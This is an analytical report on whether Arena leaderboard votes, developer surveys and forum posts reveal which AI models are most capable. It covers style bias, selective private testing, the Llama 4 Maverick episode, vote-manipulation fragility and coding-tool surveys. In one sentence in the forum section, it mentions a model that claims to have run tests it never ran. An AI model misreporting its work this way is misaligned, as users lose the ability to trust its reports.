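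In 37 of the 500 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People picked the more correct report in 15 of these pairs (40.5%), while the three judges picked it in 29, 25 and 29. One sampled comparison involved a survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event such as death or relapse. The user preferred the report with stronger charts. All three judges preferred the other report, and two explained that it dealt properly with subjects whose outcome was still unknown and did not treat a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

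This result is suggestive, but it rests on only 37 pairs. The margin of error on the human figure is about 16 points either way, so the users' true rate could be 50%, the rate expected if they ignored both correctness and presentation. The comparison also favours the AI judges, because the same three models had decided which report was more correct. AI judges are not a safe standard in general either, since *Style Outweighs Substance* found that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, meaning how well a model behaves as people intend. The 37 pairs still cast doubt on the idea that people reliably put correctness first when the work is their own.

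### Do experts vote differently?

The best comparison has experts and ordinary voters judge the same answers. In the small test by Chiang and colleagues, both groups ranked the same model first, but the experts gave it a much larger lead. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 pairs of answers from their search data. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original user 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is at least nine points. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because only the user knew what the question was for.

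Arena has far more data on expert questions than on expert judges. Since November 2025 it has published a separate ranking, Arena Expert, which uses only the 5.5% of prompts that show the deepest reasoning and are the most specific. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared this ranking with the general one for 139 models, using data from December 1, 2025, with style control applied. In the general ranking, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460 and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1,465. On expert prompts, they scored 1,545 and 1,440, respectively. At those scores, Opus 4.5 would beat Grok 4.1 about 65% of the time on expert prompts, compared with about half the time on general prompts.

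The same change of prompts favoured some developers over others. Anthropic's models gained 22 points on average, while OpenAI's lost 3 and Google's lost 15. Google's average is a poor measure of its best work, because its small open models did very badly on expert prompts while Gemini 3 Pro gained 9 points. Models that reason at length before answering also tended to gain, as one would expect if the expert prompts were harder.

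These figures can't show whether experts are better judges, because both the prompts and the voters changed. The wider gap between models could arise because experts ask harder questions, on which strong models can do better than weak ones, because experts are better at recognizing the stronger answer, or both. Either way, votes on expert prompts are more informative than the general ranking about which developer has the most capable model, though they cover only about one prompt in eighteen.

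### The case for counting preferences

Defenders of voting reply that much of the apparent bias reflects a reasonable view of quality. Arena argues that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because a chat model has to communicate, and formatting and prose are part of that. Sun and colleagues make a similar point about data analysis, where people with a practical question often want to find the main results quickly, and a clear chart helps them more than a page of qualifications. A grader who rewards every stated limitation can undervalue a report that its reader would use.

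Another argument for user votes is that they cover a wider range of questions than some standard tests. Miroyan and colleagues found that people using their search arena asked for a simple fact in only 19% of prompts, and otherwise asked for recommendations, analysis, guidance or help with writing. SimpleQA, one of the standard tests of search models, consists of simple factual questions. Even *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which criticises Arena for giving some developers more data and private testing than others, grants that open-ended prompts can capture uses that a model's developers did not foresee.

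Both arguments are sound, but they support a narrower claim than "the winner is the most capable". Clarity and freedom from hidden errors are both part of quality, but voters are the right judges only of clarity and have no special standing on hidden errors. Votes on real, open prompts cover unforeseen needs, but mostly those of people who enjoy testing AI models, so the prompts aren't a fair sample of what people need. About 30% of the prompts that Jung and colleagues studied concerned programming, and visitors asked 205 times, in slightly different words, how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Arena does limit how often the most repeated prompts can count.

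### Where a vote is good evidence

A vote is good evidence of capability when the task is hard enough for the models to differ and the voter can see whether the result works. Programming tasks fit this well when the user can run the result, as with a web application whose buttons they can click. Votes are also good evidence about explanations, recommendations and most writing, because much of the goal is the reader's own response. In these cases, though, votes measure skill at communication more than skill at reasoning.

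Mathematics falls in the middle, with a correlation of 0.71 between votes and correctness in the data Jung and colleagues studied. The Chinese model MiniMax-M1, which was 19th overall, ranked first in votes on mathematics and fourth in accuracy. Votes can therefore identify a group of strong models in a subject like this, but they are too imprecise to rank the models within that group.

User impressions are weak evidence of capability in factual research and statistical analysis, because voters can easily miss errors and tend to like citations and charts. They are even weaker on political disputes, where a vote may reflect only which side the voter is on, and nearly worthless on prompts that every leading model handles well.

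## Can a ranking rise without a better model?

A model can rise in Arena's ranking without becoming more capable. Its developer can test many versions and publish only the best result, train on conversations from Arena, or enter a version it never releases. When scores are close, a few votes can also change the order.

Much of the evidence comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which researchers at Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions published in April 2025. They combined records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. The researchers had a stake in the outcome because Cohere has its own models on Arena, and they began asking questions after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals. However, Arena accepts several of their facts.

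### Private tests

A developer can put an unreleased model on Arena under a code name. Visitors vote on it without learning what it is. Arena then gives the developer the results and takes the model down. The public sees a score only if the developer releases the model.

The researchers sampled contests from January to March 2025 and counted 27 code-named models from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, had 16 more in Arena's ranking for models that read images. Private testing could also explain some quick changes at the top. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model took the lead a day later. No company trains a new model in a week, so the researchers concluded that Google had probably been testing several versions at once.

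The paper called this an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. The site, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It said that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that Cohere had tested nine since January, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. LMArena did not dispute that Meta had tested 27. It also promised to "explicitly state" in future that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the old rules had not made this clear. The policy was not entirely secret, but the large companies used it far more than academic laboratories did.

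According to The Decoder, LMArena also stressed that it ranks only the model a developer finally releases. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison objected that this missed the paper's most interesting point. Ranking only released models does not stop a company from testing dozens of models and publishing only the highest score.

### A better version or a luckier score

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, which corresponds to the ±10 margin Gemini 4 Carbon had in November. Because the versions are equally good, their scores differ only by random error. The largest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the winning score will be about 10 points too high on average.

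| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 3 points |
| 10 | 8 points |
| 27 | 10 points |
| 50 | 11 points |

A ten-point gap changes the predicted win rate by only about 1.5 percentage points, but in the November text ranking it separated third place from eighth.

LMArena's simulation gave almost the same result, a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had reported much larger gains from its simulation, although its text gives about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on that simulation, LMArena's staff objected that the size of the gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions varied. They also argued that the simulation mixed the effect of choosing a better model with the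 effect of choosing a luckier score.

Suppose instead that the 27 versions differ in their true scores, with a standard deviation of 10 points, while the standard error remains 5. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2 points, and the best of them will be about 22 points above the average version. Of that lead, 10² / (10² + 5²), or 80%, reflects a real difference. The chosen version is therefore about 18 points better than average, and luck accounts for the other four or so.

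New votes reduce only the part of a score that came from luck. If a model has 3,000 votes from private testing and the site pools them with another 3,000 collected after release, half of that part remains. After 27,000 new votes, a tenth remains. This bias does shrink towards zero, as LMArena says, but newspapers and forecasters give a score the most attention in its first days, when the bias is largest.

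The 18 points do not shrink over time, and LMArena argued that this is good because a benchmark should help developers find their best models. That argument holds for anyone who wants to know which released model voters prefer, but less well for comparing companies. A company that tries 27 versions can match voters' taste in tone and presentation more closely than one that tries a single version, even if their models are equally capable. In one of the paper's simulations, the weaker of two model families ranked higher because its developer could choose among several versions.

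Cohere's researchers also tried this on the real site by entering the same model, Aya Vision 8B, under two different names without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the margins of error, roughly ±20 on each score, overlapped. That is correct, but a developer can exploit noise by publishing the higher of two scores. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap slightly exceeds its margin of error, so at least some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

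### More contests and more data

Arena did not show all models equally often. The researchers found that a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of a day's contests, compared with 22% for one from xAI and 3.3% for one from the small company Reka. LMArena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

Appearing more often does not by itself raise a model's score, but it gives the developer more of visitors' prompts. A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt sent to that model. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers had to rely on public data or request up to 20% of the data involving its model. The paper estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%.

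LMArena disputed the paper's figure for the share of data that went to open models, which anyone can download, saying it was 40.9% rather than 8.8%. The gap comes mostly from how "open" is defined. The current text of the paper gives 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models and 29.7% for another 83 whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are public. Together that is 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. The low number is therefore wrong for open models in general, but the paper's broader claim stands, since about three fifths of the data went to companies that keep their models closed.

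To estimate how much such data help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They gave each copy the 500 English prompts of ArenaHard, a fixed test built from difficult Arena questions, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
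|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The often-quoted 112% gain is a relative increase, from 23.5% to 49.9%, or about 26 percentage points. LMArena correctly objected that no human had voted in this experiment, so it could not show that a model would gain 112% on Arena itself. The researchers defend the experiment by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena's rankings, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena's data.

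The researchers took the flat scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because practice at answering chat questions would not normally teach a model many new facts, so the model could have become a better assistant without doing better on MMLU. The experiment does show that a developer can greatly improve a small model's results on Arena-style prompts without improving its general knowledge. The effect would probably be smaller on a leading model, which has already had far more training on conversations.

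The data is even more useful to developers because some prompts repeat. In 197,217 conversations that Cohere received through Arena, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Visitors' questions are harder to learn in advance than a fixed test, but a developer with one month's prompts has already seen some of those that will appear the next month.

### Llama 4 Maverick

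Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025. Its launch post, which Willison's *llama 4* reproduces, advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was not the model people could download. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the public model did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen.

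Two days after the release, LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" (The Verge Today, *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*). The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

The experimental version fell only from second to fifth when style control was switched on, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Length and formatting can therefore explain only a small part of its advantage over the public version. The rest must have come from qualities that style control didn't correct for, perhaps including the friendly tone. Luck isn't a plausible explanation, because picking the best of 27 equally good versions would add only about 10 points. Voters really did prefer the experimental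 version, but Meta released a different model.

The public Maverick was a respectable model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. That index and the list that placed it 32nd cover different models, so the two ranks are not directly comparable, but neither supports the claim that Meta was in second place.

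### The rules since then

Arena has since closed the loophole exposed by the Maverick case. Its policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score before general release to confirm in writing that the tested model and the public one are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The model must also remain available for at least 30 days.

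Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the developer tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has received enough votes after its release. Arena originally planned to apply the label only when a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The adopted rule covers more models but has no public vote threshold.

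The response to the paper's five recommendations was mixed.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every test score and allow no withdrawals | Developers can still withdraw unreleased models, and their results stay private |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Several versions allowed, with no fixed limit |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
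| Choose contests to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Usually equal odds for each public model, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Public list |

Arena's list of retired models is a response to a complaint that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although Arena had officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can affect the rankings because visitors' questions change. If a model is good at programming and Arena retires it before programming questions become common, its old votes will understate how well it would do today.

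Arena has been less consistent about publishing votes. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to release all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. The current policy says that Arena releases "a fraction" of its data, though Arena maintains that outsiders can audit the ranking with what is public.

The site's policy requires at least one public model in every contest and two in at least 20% of contests, so up to 80% of contests could now include an unreleased model. The rules reduce the role of luck in published scores and make it harder to switch models, but a company can still use many private tests to learn what voters like.

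### How few votes can change first place

A few votes can change a close ranking, even when every developer follows the rules. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) examined 57,477 older Arena votes on 64 models. They estimated how much each vote affected the scores, changed the most influential ones and recalculated the ranking. Removing five votes, adding nine or reversing three was enough to put a different model first. In an earlier study, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, researchers from MIT and IBM changed first place by removing only two votes from a set of the same size, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*.

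These numbers mostly show how close the top two models were. In this data set, a model had about 1,800 votes on average, so reversing one vote changes its win rate by about 0.06 percentage points and its score by less than half a point. Three reversed votes can change the leader only if the top two models are within a few points of each other, and in that case a careful reader can already see from the confidence intervals that the order is unreliable.

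Oyarhoseini and colleagues ran a stricter test that took these intervals into account. They counted how many votes would have to be reversed to put the 23rd-ranked model ahead of the 22nd with no overlap between their intervals. One reversal was enough to swap their places, and a clear lead took only 12 out of 57,477 votes. These are worst cases, however, in which someone picks the votes that matter most and changes them all in the same direction. Thirty changes made at random hardly affected the overall order, and even 30 well-chosen reversals changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 possible pairs of models.

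Some rankings are also more sensitive than others to changes in a few votes. In a set of 10,501 votes on web applications, reversing 12 votes or removing 179 was enough to change first place. In MT-Bench, a set of 3,355 expert judgments, the change required 46 reversals, a far larger share of the votes. Rankings are fragile when the top models are close, but even a small data set can be quite robust if it has a clear winner.

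The same reasoning applies to Google's lead in November. If about 100 of Gemini 4 Carbon's 4,262 votes had gone the other way, its 16-point lead over Meta's Muse Wonder would have disappeared. The text ranking had more than nine million votes in total, but the lead depended mainly on the few thousand that involved the new models.

### Deliberate manipulation

Someone who wanted to promote a model could try to recognise its answers, even though the models' names are hidden, and vote for it each time. Others could vote against a rival or vote at random. In simulations by Oyarhoseini and colleagues, moving a model into or out of a top group took 74 interventions on average. The simulated manipulator knew the existing scores and could recalculate them after each step, which makes the task easier than it would be on the live site. The study measures how vulnerable a ranking is to manipulation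 and does not show how often people have attempted it.

Arena's main defence, apart from hiding the models' names, is a filter introduced in September 2025 that removes votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In January 2026 Arena began to apply its other checks, including the one for answers that reveal a model's identity, more consistently across its rankings, and reported that models' positions changed little. This is mildly reassuring about the votes those checks can catch. But a careful manipulator would try to vote like an ordinary user, and nobody can tell from the filter's results how many such people it misses.

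### Who pays Arena

Arena began in 2023 as a Berkeley research project and is now a company with a financial interest in the developers it ranks. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation. Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, named OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers. In October it raised another $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation, in a round led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

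The money comes from AI Evaluations, a service that sells AI developers and other companies detailed analyses based on visitors' feedback. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that the service's annualized revenue was $100 million, up from $30 million in December. Customers pay according to how much they use.

Arena wrote in its October announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and that it was taking on this role (quoted in IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). No evidence has emerged that paying customers get higher scores, and such favours would be risky for a business that depends on trust. Arena also publishes its ranking code, which helps outsiders check how it turns votes into scores.

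The more realistic concern is that rules that would make the ranking fairer, such as a strict limit on private tests or a requirement to publish all of them, could also make Arena less useful to its largest customers. Paid analyses may also widen the gap in data access that the researchers found in 2025, since a rich developer can buy more feedback than a university can. Outsiders can recalculate scores from the votes Arena releases, but they cannot work out how much of a new model's score is due to selection because they cannot see how many versions the developer tried first.

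## How much do programmers' opinions of their tools reveal?

Programmers who answer a survey have often worked with a tool for weeks or months, while a voter on Arena may have read only two answers. An AI developer also can't raise its survey result by privately testing 27 versions of a model. But programmers know which product they are using, their employers may have chosen it, and surveys mostly ask what they use or like, not which model is most capable.

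### The main surveys of 2026

JetBrains, which makes editing software for programmers and sells its own AI tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional programmers worldwide between May and July 2026. *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 39% used Claude Code at work, 21% used GitHub Copilot and 16% used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In JetBrains' January survey of more than 10,000 professionals, Copilot led with 29%, while Claude Code had 18% and Codex had 3%, according to *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026).

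Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, published its annual survey on October 6, with 30,903 responses from 169 countries (Stack Overflow, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were "neck and neck" in the use of their models, with Google a distant third (Stack Overflow, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 2026). Slightly more people wanted to keep using Anthropic's models than OpenAI's. Among coding agents, Claude Code led Copilot 66% to 59%, but a smaller survey of 1,100 people in late April had put Copilot ahead (Stack Overflow, *Agents on a leash*, 2026).

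*The Pragmatic Engineer*, a newsletter for software engineers, surveyed its subscribers at the start of 2026 and got more than 900 responses. Its report, *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026), describes Claude Code as dominating tool use. According to the website COR Summit (2026), 46% of respondents named Claude Code the tool they loved most, against 19% for Cursor, an AI-based code editor, and 9% for Copilot.

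| Survey | When | Respondents | Most-used coding tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains | January | over 10,000 | Copilot 29%, Claude Code and Cursor 18% |
| The Pragmatic Engineer | January–February | over 900 | Claude Code first |
| Stack Overflow | Late April | 1,100 | Copilot 61%, Claude Code 51% |
| JetBrains | May–July | over 15,000 | Claude Code 39%, Copilot 21%, Codex 16% |
| Stack Overflow | Published in October | over 30,000 | Claude Code 66%, Copilot 59% |

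The first two surveys took place at nearly the same time but had different tools in the lead. Chance can't explain the difference, because Copilot's 11-point lead in January is far larger than the random error in a sample of 10,000. The more likely reason is that subscribers to a software engineering newsletter take up new tools sooner than other programmers.

The surveys agree much better about the direction of change. A year earlier, Copilot was the most-used AI tool in the newsletter's survey, and half of respondents had used it (The Pragmatic Engineer, 2025). Copilot also fell from first place to third in a survey by Jellyfish (2026), a company that sells software for managing engineering teams, while Claude Code took first. Claude Code hadn't been an option on Jellyfish's previous questionnaire, so the size of its rise is uncertain. But several surveys with different samples show programmers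 moving from Copilot to Claude Code, which is stronger evidence than any single percentage.

### Who answers, and when

JetBrains recruited most of its January sample through Instagram advertisements and, in China, through the site Zhihu. About 16% came from its own research panel. The advertisements sensibly didn't mention AI, because JetBrains wanted to avoid attracting enthusiasts or sceptics. *State of Web Dev AI survey* (beSpacific, 2026) reproduces a warning from the organisers of a survey of web programmers that people who already use AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it.

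JetBrains also set quotas by region and then weighted the answers. If a region has 40% of the world's programmers but supplies only 20% of the responses, each response from it counts double, and responses from elsewhere count for less. JetBrains weighted both surveys by region and familiarity with its products. It also weighted the January survey by coding experience, and the summer survey by employment status and programming language. Claude Code's rise from 18% to 39% therefore reflects both a real change and some difference between the surveys, although a difference in weighting is unlikely to account for a doubling.

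Weighting can correct only for measured characteristics. If people who respond to advertisements are more enthusiastic about new tools than their colleagues in the same region, weighting by region won't remove that bias. JetBrains (2025) says it can't rule out unexpected fluctuations in its data.

Stack Overflow has less control over who responds. It promotes the survey mainly on its own website, blog and email list, so frequent users of the site are more likely to see it (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026). The total of 30,903 responses is also misleading for questions about AI, because only 14,428 people, fewer than half, said how they felt about using AI tools. The survey had 103 questions, and the people who got as far as the AI questions may differ from those who didn't.

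The mix of respondents can change a survey's result even when nobody changes tools. In 2025, 45% of professional programmers but only 30% of people learning to code used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). In a sample of only professionals and learners, Claude Sonnet's share would be 43.5% if 10% were learners and 39% if 40% were.

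The two surveys' percentages may also have different bases. JetBrains gives shares of all professional programmers. Stack Overflow's 66% for Claude Code seems to be a share of coding-agent users, who were 66% of AI users. If so, Claude Code's share of all AI users was about 44% (0.66 × 0.66), close to JetBrains' 39%. The same calculation gives Copilot 39%, still nearly twice JetBrains' figure. The different bases may therefore explain the gap for Claude Code, but the gap for Copilot seems to reflect a real difference between the two samples.

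When a survey was conducted matters because the tools change within months. JetBrains collected its January data before OpenAI launched a desktop app for Codex and promoted it in ChatGPT. By the summer, Codex's share had grown about fivefold. None of these surveys covers Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Fable 5.2, which led different rankings in November, because even Stack Overflow published its results before either model came out.

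### What the employer decides

Many programmers don't choose their own tools. In January, 40% of programmers at companies with more than 5,000 employees used Copilot, compared with 29% of all programmers. In the newsletter's survey, according to COR Summit, 56% of those at companies with more than 10,000 employees used Copilot, while 75% of those at small startups used Claude Code. The site attributes Copilot's strength in large companies to slow purchasing, existing contracts with GitHub and a preference for Microsoft's products, none of which is a judgment about which model is better.

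Companies can also keep using a tool after their reasons for buying it no longer apply. In *How 10 tech companies choose the next generation of dev tools*, Orosz (2026) recalls that choosing AI tools was simple in mid-2024, when most companies bought Copilot licences and used ChatGPT. A programmer who still had Copilot in January 2026 may have been using it because a manager chose it when there was little else to buy.

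Employers may impose Claude Code as well as Copilot, so programmers' use of it may not reflect their own choice. LeadDev's *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?* (2026), a report on engineering leaders, found that 78% had adopted Claude Code but only 50% used it daily. One leader blamed purchasing and said engineers were going around the approved tools to find something better. By September, therefore, the approved tool could be Claude Code. The reasons for using it may have become more mixed as it spread, which makes its 39% in the summer harder to interpret than its 18% in January.

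JetBrains goes further, arguing from its January data that product excellence now outweighs the convenience of staying with one company's software. Claude Code's growth and Copilot's fall to 21% by the summer fit this argument. But when JetBrains made it, Copilot was still the most widely used tool and did best in the companies where switching is hardest. Quality was clearly attracting users, but many others were still staying because of contracts.

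### Awareness, use, satisfaction and capability

A programmer may have heard of a tool without using it, use it without liking it, and like it without thinking that it has the most capable model. Surveys often report these answers side by side, and readers can easily mistake one for another. JetBrains' two surveys report both how many people know each of four tools and how many use it at work, so readers can estimate what share of the people who know a tool use it at work.

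| Tool | Aware, January | Use, January | Users among the aware | Aware, summer | Use, summer | Users among the aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 76% | 29% | 38% | 79% | 21% | 27% |
| Cursor | 69% | 18% | 26% | 75% | 12% | 16% |
| Codex | 27% | 3% | 11% | 65% | 16% | 25% |
| Google Antigravity | 29% | 6% | 21% | 47% | 6% | 13% |

Publicity accounts for part of Codex's growth. If the share of people who used it among those who knew about it had stayed at 11%, greater awareness alone would have raised its use from 3% to about 7%. The rest of the rise to 16% came from an increase in that share. The additional users may have found the model better, but the desktop app, the price or the promotion in ChatGPT could also have persuaded them. Google's Antigravity became much better known without gaining any users overall. That is a poor sign for the product, but it doesn't show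 that Google's models are weak, because people can use them in other tools.

Satisfaction is closer to a judgment of quality. In January Claude Code had the highest satisfaction in JetBrains' survey, at 91%, and a net promoter score of 54. A net promoter score is normally the percentage of users very likely to recommend a product minus the percentage unlikely to, and ranges from −100 to 100.

A survey that asks only current users misses the people who gave up. Suppose 100 programmers try a tool, 40 dislike it and leave, and 55 of the remaining 60 are satisfied. Its satisfaction rate is 92%, although only 55% of the people who tried it were satisfied. People who can easily switch are more likely to leave than people whose employers require the tool, so this bias probably inflates the ratings of freely chosen tools the most. Unhappy Copilot users in large companies, for example, may have to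 keep using it, so the survey would include their bad ratings.

People can also dislike a tool for reasons unrelated to how well it works. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026) reports that Grok, xAI's model, was the most disliked in a 2026 survey of web programmers, and that many respondents gave moral or political objections. In the same survey, ChatGPT led in use, while Claude led in sentiment and in what programmers paid for with their own money. Grok's unpopularity is useful for predicting its sales to programmers, but it doesn't show that xAI has the weakest models.

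None of these questions compares models on the same task. The closest in JetBrains' survey is the question about which tool people use most. Claude Code was the main tool for 31% of programmers, or almost 80% of those who used it. Many of them had probably tried other tools, so their choice is some evidence of relative quality. Price, habit and usage limits also affect that choice, but less than they affect whether someone has ever tried the tool.

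### The same developer, a different product

A tool's popularity is an especially poor measure of its AI developer's position when people use that developer's models in several ways. In January, 18% of programmers used Claude Code at work, while 3% used OpenAI's Codex. But Codex's share understated programmers' use of OpenAI's models, since 28% used the ordinary ChatGPT chatbot for coding at work, compared with 7% for Claude's chatbot.

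JetBrains' published figures don't show how many programmers used both products from the same company, but between 28% and 31% must have used ChatGPT or Codex, and between 18% and 25% must have used Claude Code or Claude's chatbot. OpenAI therefore reached more programmers through these products than Anthropic did, even though Anthropic had the more popular coding agent by far. This may be why Anthropic and OpenAI were so close in Stack Overflow's question about models while Claude Code led in the question about agents.

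Copilot creates the opposite problem, because one product can run models from several AI developers. A programmer who praises Copilot may be praising a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, or the way Copilot finds the relevant files. Unless survey respondents also report which model they select, researchers can't attribute their opinions to the right company. Even then, nobody can reliably separate the effects of the model from those of the harness from memory.

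### How a forum reaches a consensus

Forum opinions don't come from a planned sample of programmers. Within hours of a release, people post their first impressions, others respond, and a view such as "the new model is better at planning but worse at following instructions" can become widely accepted among people who have never tried the model. Such a view may be right, but the number of people who repeat it is a poor guide to how many have checked it.

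The first people to post about a new model are those with early access, a paid subscription and enough interest to try it on release day. They tend to have ambitious projects, and their experience may not match an ordinary user's. *State of Agentic Coders* (2026), a survey of programmers who use coding agents, reports that most respondents were writing prompts, reviewing code and making small corrections. Despite the impression social media gives, they were not running large teams of agents. The survey had only 199 valid responses, but the result is more striking because a survey about coding agents should attract enthusiasts.

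People with a strong reaction are also more likely to post. Suppose a model works well for 95% of its users and badly for 5%, and the unhappy users are ten times as likely to write about it. About a third of the posts (50 out of 145) will then be complaints. Posts also overrepresent spectacular results that only a few people get. A reader of the forum can't find out the real numbers, because the forum doesn't show how many satisfied users never posted.

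Copying does even more damage because it makes many opinions only as informative as a few. Suppose two models differ slightly, and each user who tests both has a 60% chance of identifying the better one. If 101 people test the models separately and vote, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If only the first three test them and the other 98 repeat the majority view of those three, the majority will be right only about 65% of the time. A reader sees 101 opinions in both cases, and the group that copied looks more certain because nearly everyone agrees.

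Real forums fall between these extremes. A formula from sampling theory shows how quickly the value of extra opinions declines. If any two opinions have a correlation of ρ, then n opinions give as much information about the average as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.05 between opinions, a thousand posts carry about as much information as 20 independent opinions, and a million posts carry hardly any more. Opinions from people who had no contact with each other, such as programmers in different countries or companies, are therefore better evidence than more posts from the same thread.

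Open online polls have some of the same weaknesses. In *El estado de la IA para programadores*, the Spanish-speaking programmer and broadcaster midudev (2026) asks visitors who is winning the AI battle among programmers. Of the first 3,297 voters, 865 were in Spain and only 98 in the United States. The answer options also affect the result. Cursor has its own option, while DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM, from four different Chinese developers, share one. The poll can't show which of the four its voters admire, and combining them could put "Chinese open models" ahead of a company that is more popular than any one of them.

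Still, forum posts can reveal things that blind votes miss. A programmer who has used a model for a week may notice that it forgets instructions in long sessions or claims to have run tests that it never ran. If the post includes the prompt and the output, others can try to reproduce the problem. Such a report is more useful than many posts saying that a model "feels smarter", even if the writer is a fan of a rival company.

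### What a name does to a rating

People in a forum or survey know which product they are judging, so it matters how much a name can change their opinion. Experiments show that labels and descriptions affect people's opinions, but these experiments compared AI with no AI or with humans, not one AI developer with another.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), researchers gave people word puzzles and falsely told some of them that an AI system was adjusting the difficulty. The people who believed this rated their performance higher, but their error rate was no different. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), researchers told participants to expect poor performance from a fake AI. The participants still did better and responded faster when they believed it was helping. The results conflict on whether belief changes real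 performance, but in both studies, believing in a nonexistent AI had a measurable effect. The second study also suggests that an AI's bad reputation doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of believing it is helping.

A more recent experiment measured the effects of a label and of the text itself on the same scale. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated written advice from people and from an AI model, which the researchers labelled as human or AI regardless of its real source. AI-written advice scored 0.59 points higher than human-written advice. Advice labelled as human scored 0.31 points higher than advice labelled as AI, so the label had about half as much effect as the difference between the texts.

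That ratio is a reason for caution when comparing leading models. The two kinds of text in this experiment differed a great deal, while the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are often hard to tell apart on an ordinary task. If a company's name had even a fraction of the effect of the word "AI", it could outweigh a small difference in quality. But this study can't be used to estimate the size of a brand effect, because choosing between two AI developers is different from choosing between a person and a machine.

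AI developers give models names like "pro", "mini" or "flash", which create expectations about how they will perform. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) argues that such expectations can influence people's judgments, particularly when quality is subjective or hard to check. Programmers can test whether code runs, which should limit the effect. Testing helps less when they judge whether the code is well designed or whether an explanation is insightful.

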